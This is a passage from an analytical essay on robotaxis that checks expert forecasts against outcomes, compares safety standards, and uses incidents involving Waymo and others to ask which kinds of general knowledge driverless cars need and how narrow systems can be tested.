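| No US taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Brooks, 2018 | A similar service, with remote help, existed in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
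| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | Likely to hold, since Waymo had 13 operating areas in November |
| Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel is years from realistic deployment | Brooks, January 2026 | Entered service in September |
| People will see the industry as an "epic fail" in a few years | Marcus, 2023 | Wrong so far |
| Driverless taxis will stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in good weather, in 2025 | Marcus, January 2025 | Held |
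| Transformers, the networks behind large language models, won't lead to Level 5 | Marcus, 2023 | Undecided |

Brooks doesn't accept that the San Francisco service clearly proved his forecast wrong, because he had meant a taxi with no human help. He also argues that these cars don't do everything Level 4 requires. SAE International's standard is less strict than his reading, since one of its examples of Level 4 is a car that gets a new path from a remote worker. But Brooks fairly points out that Waymo still chooses some of his pick-up and drop-off points.

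The Tesla forecast looks more clearly wrong. According to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, started operating in Austin in September 2026. Tesla had only 476 robotaxis in Texas later that month, so it is debatable whether this counts as "realistic deployment".

Marcus's forecasts have become milder. He published his forecast for 2025 in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. In the 2029 forecasts listed on the prediction market Manifold, under the title *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, driverless taxi rides are common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people. An industry that reached that point would hardly be an epic failure. The sceptics were right about how slowly the cars would spread, but too pessimistic about whether a useful service could exist.

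### The standard decides much of the answer

People in this debate often apply different tests. Some ask whether a car can drive itself in selected cities, and others ask whether it can do so everywhere. Some compare average crash rates, while others look for mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

| | Fewer injury crashes than people on average | No failure that a careful person would easily avoid |
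|---|---|---|
| Level 4 in selected cities | Waymo's cars meet this on surface streets, with remote help | Not met, since cars still pass school buses and enter closed lanes |
| Level 5 everywhere | Untested | Untested, and the most likely to need broad general intelligence |

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who judges the cars by their average performance. He or she calls them a public health breakthrough and points out that researchers stop a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. This is a serious argument, since more than 39,000 Americans die on the roads in a year. But unlike a drug after its trial, Waymo's cars keep getting new software and moving into new cities. The comparison therefore best supports putting more driverless cars on streets like those where they already have a good record.

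California's regulator applied something closer to the stricter test when it banned Waymo from freeways, since the company had reported no injuries from the closed-lane events. Both tests are reasonable, because the average shows how many people get hurt, and a mistake any careful driver would avoid may be a sign of a fault that will do more harm elsewhere.

Cities could also reduce the general intelligence that driving needs by changing the roads. In replies to comments on his 2019 post, Brooks predicted that autonomy would arrive in places that had modified their infrastructure. He had also expected a major city to reserve a district for driverless cars by 2031. In 2026 Brooks wrote that this forecast was at risk of being wrong, because no city except perhaps Singapore had considered the idea.

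### Which kinds of knowledge do cars lack?

"General intelligence" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a car may need some much more than others. Recent incidents suggest that narrow fixes work well for gaps in some kinds and poorly for gaps in others.

**How objects behave.** Robotaxis from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete, according to Koopman. A person knows that wet concrete is soft, but the cars could have avoided it with a simpler rule to stay out of any area that workers have marked off. That rule is enough if the car recognises the markings, which Waymo's cars have often failed to do on freeways. Fireworks are harder because nobody marks them off. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks on 4 July 2026, and one caught fire. Developers could train cars to stop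 for flames and sparks, but that wouldn't teach them about other dangerous objects.

**What people intend.** In November 2025, a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on Brooks's steep street in San Francisco when an empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to make it back up. Brooks argues that any human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round. The car finally did so, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had redirected it. If so, human help solved the problem that day, but the car would still need help at the next delivery. The car may not have needed to understand the delivery, since noticing that the load stuck out would have been enough to make it wait.

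**Authority and law.** Narrow repairs have a poor record in this area. Waymo gave the rule about stopping for school buses priority over the rule about getting out of the way, and illegal passes of school buses continued. A driver who knows that the first rule protects children and the second keeps traffic moving can work out which matters more. Without a system with that knowledge, engineers have to settle each conflict separately. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and the right priority within a pair may depend on the scene. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to correct with new training data, though Waymo's own explanation involved a rule its engineers had added.

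**Written language.** After its cars missed the closure signs in Phoenix, Waymo gave them better information about planned closures, so they could avoid closed ramps without reading signs. But cars still need to read the signs that road crews put up in an emergency. Reading also brings new risks. Koopman asks what a car will do about a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it, and whether it will still treat the student as a pedestrian.

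**Local events.** More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. As they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Small. The date was known in advance, so a calendar and a temporary ban on the area could prevent much of this next year. Koopman lists many other examples, including foot races, the first day of school and students running from their buses across a busy road just before lectures. A company could keep such a list for each of 50 cities, but hardly for every town in the country. Narrow repairs like these may therefore be enough at Level 4 but impractical at Level 5.

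Self-driving cars seem to need general knowledge most when they have to weigh one rule against another, and least when staff can send them the relevant fact in advance. This conclusion is rough, since it rests on a handful of incidents, most involving one company.

### Is a narrow system easier to test?

Even where broad knowledge would help, engineers have a reason to leave it out, because a system with fewer possible behaviours should be easier to test. A planner that outputs only a path can't refuse to drive, and if it can't read, testers don't have to try different wordings on signs. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a scene can affect what a planner does. A simulator can then run all $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. If a broader model responds to ten more features, there are more than a million combinations.

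Waymo makes a similar argument against relying on one large model. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since strict safety standards favour the company with the longest record. Brooks, who has no stake in Waymo, also expects progress with language models to come from restricting what they can do, and cites coding assistants as an example of how useful a model can become within a limited field.

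But the open road makes exhaustive testing impossible even for a narrow network, because it receives the same camera images as a broad one and any detail in them might affect its output. PlanT 2.0 came to depend on traffic cones, though nobody designed it to. Waymo writes that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and it uses an AI "critic" to look for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles. Even a rule that engineers wrote can have effects that testing misses, as Waymo's rule about priority vehicles did.

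This reply is right about the range of situations, but a narrow system's output is still easier to check. Testers can't list every scene, but software can check whether the car could brake in time on every proposed path. A model's written opinion about a scene is much harder to check. A narrow system's limits can also be more predictable. An operator knows to keep a car away from floods if it can never judge the depth of the water, but staff may come to trust a car that judges correctly 95% of the time and be unprepared when it is wrong.

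The checker can be complex. Waymo describes its own as a separate AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A checker like this may catch more mistakes than a short list of formulas, but it is harder to verify.

Developers can keep some of the advantage of a narrow system by limiting what a broad model can send to the planner. Suppose the model can send only ten hints, such as "road closed" or "give way". Testers can then run every simulated scene with each hint, including the wrong ones, which takes ten times as many tests. The results would show whether the car stays safe when it gets a wrong hint, whatever the reason for it, but not how often the model gives wrong hints on a real road.
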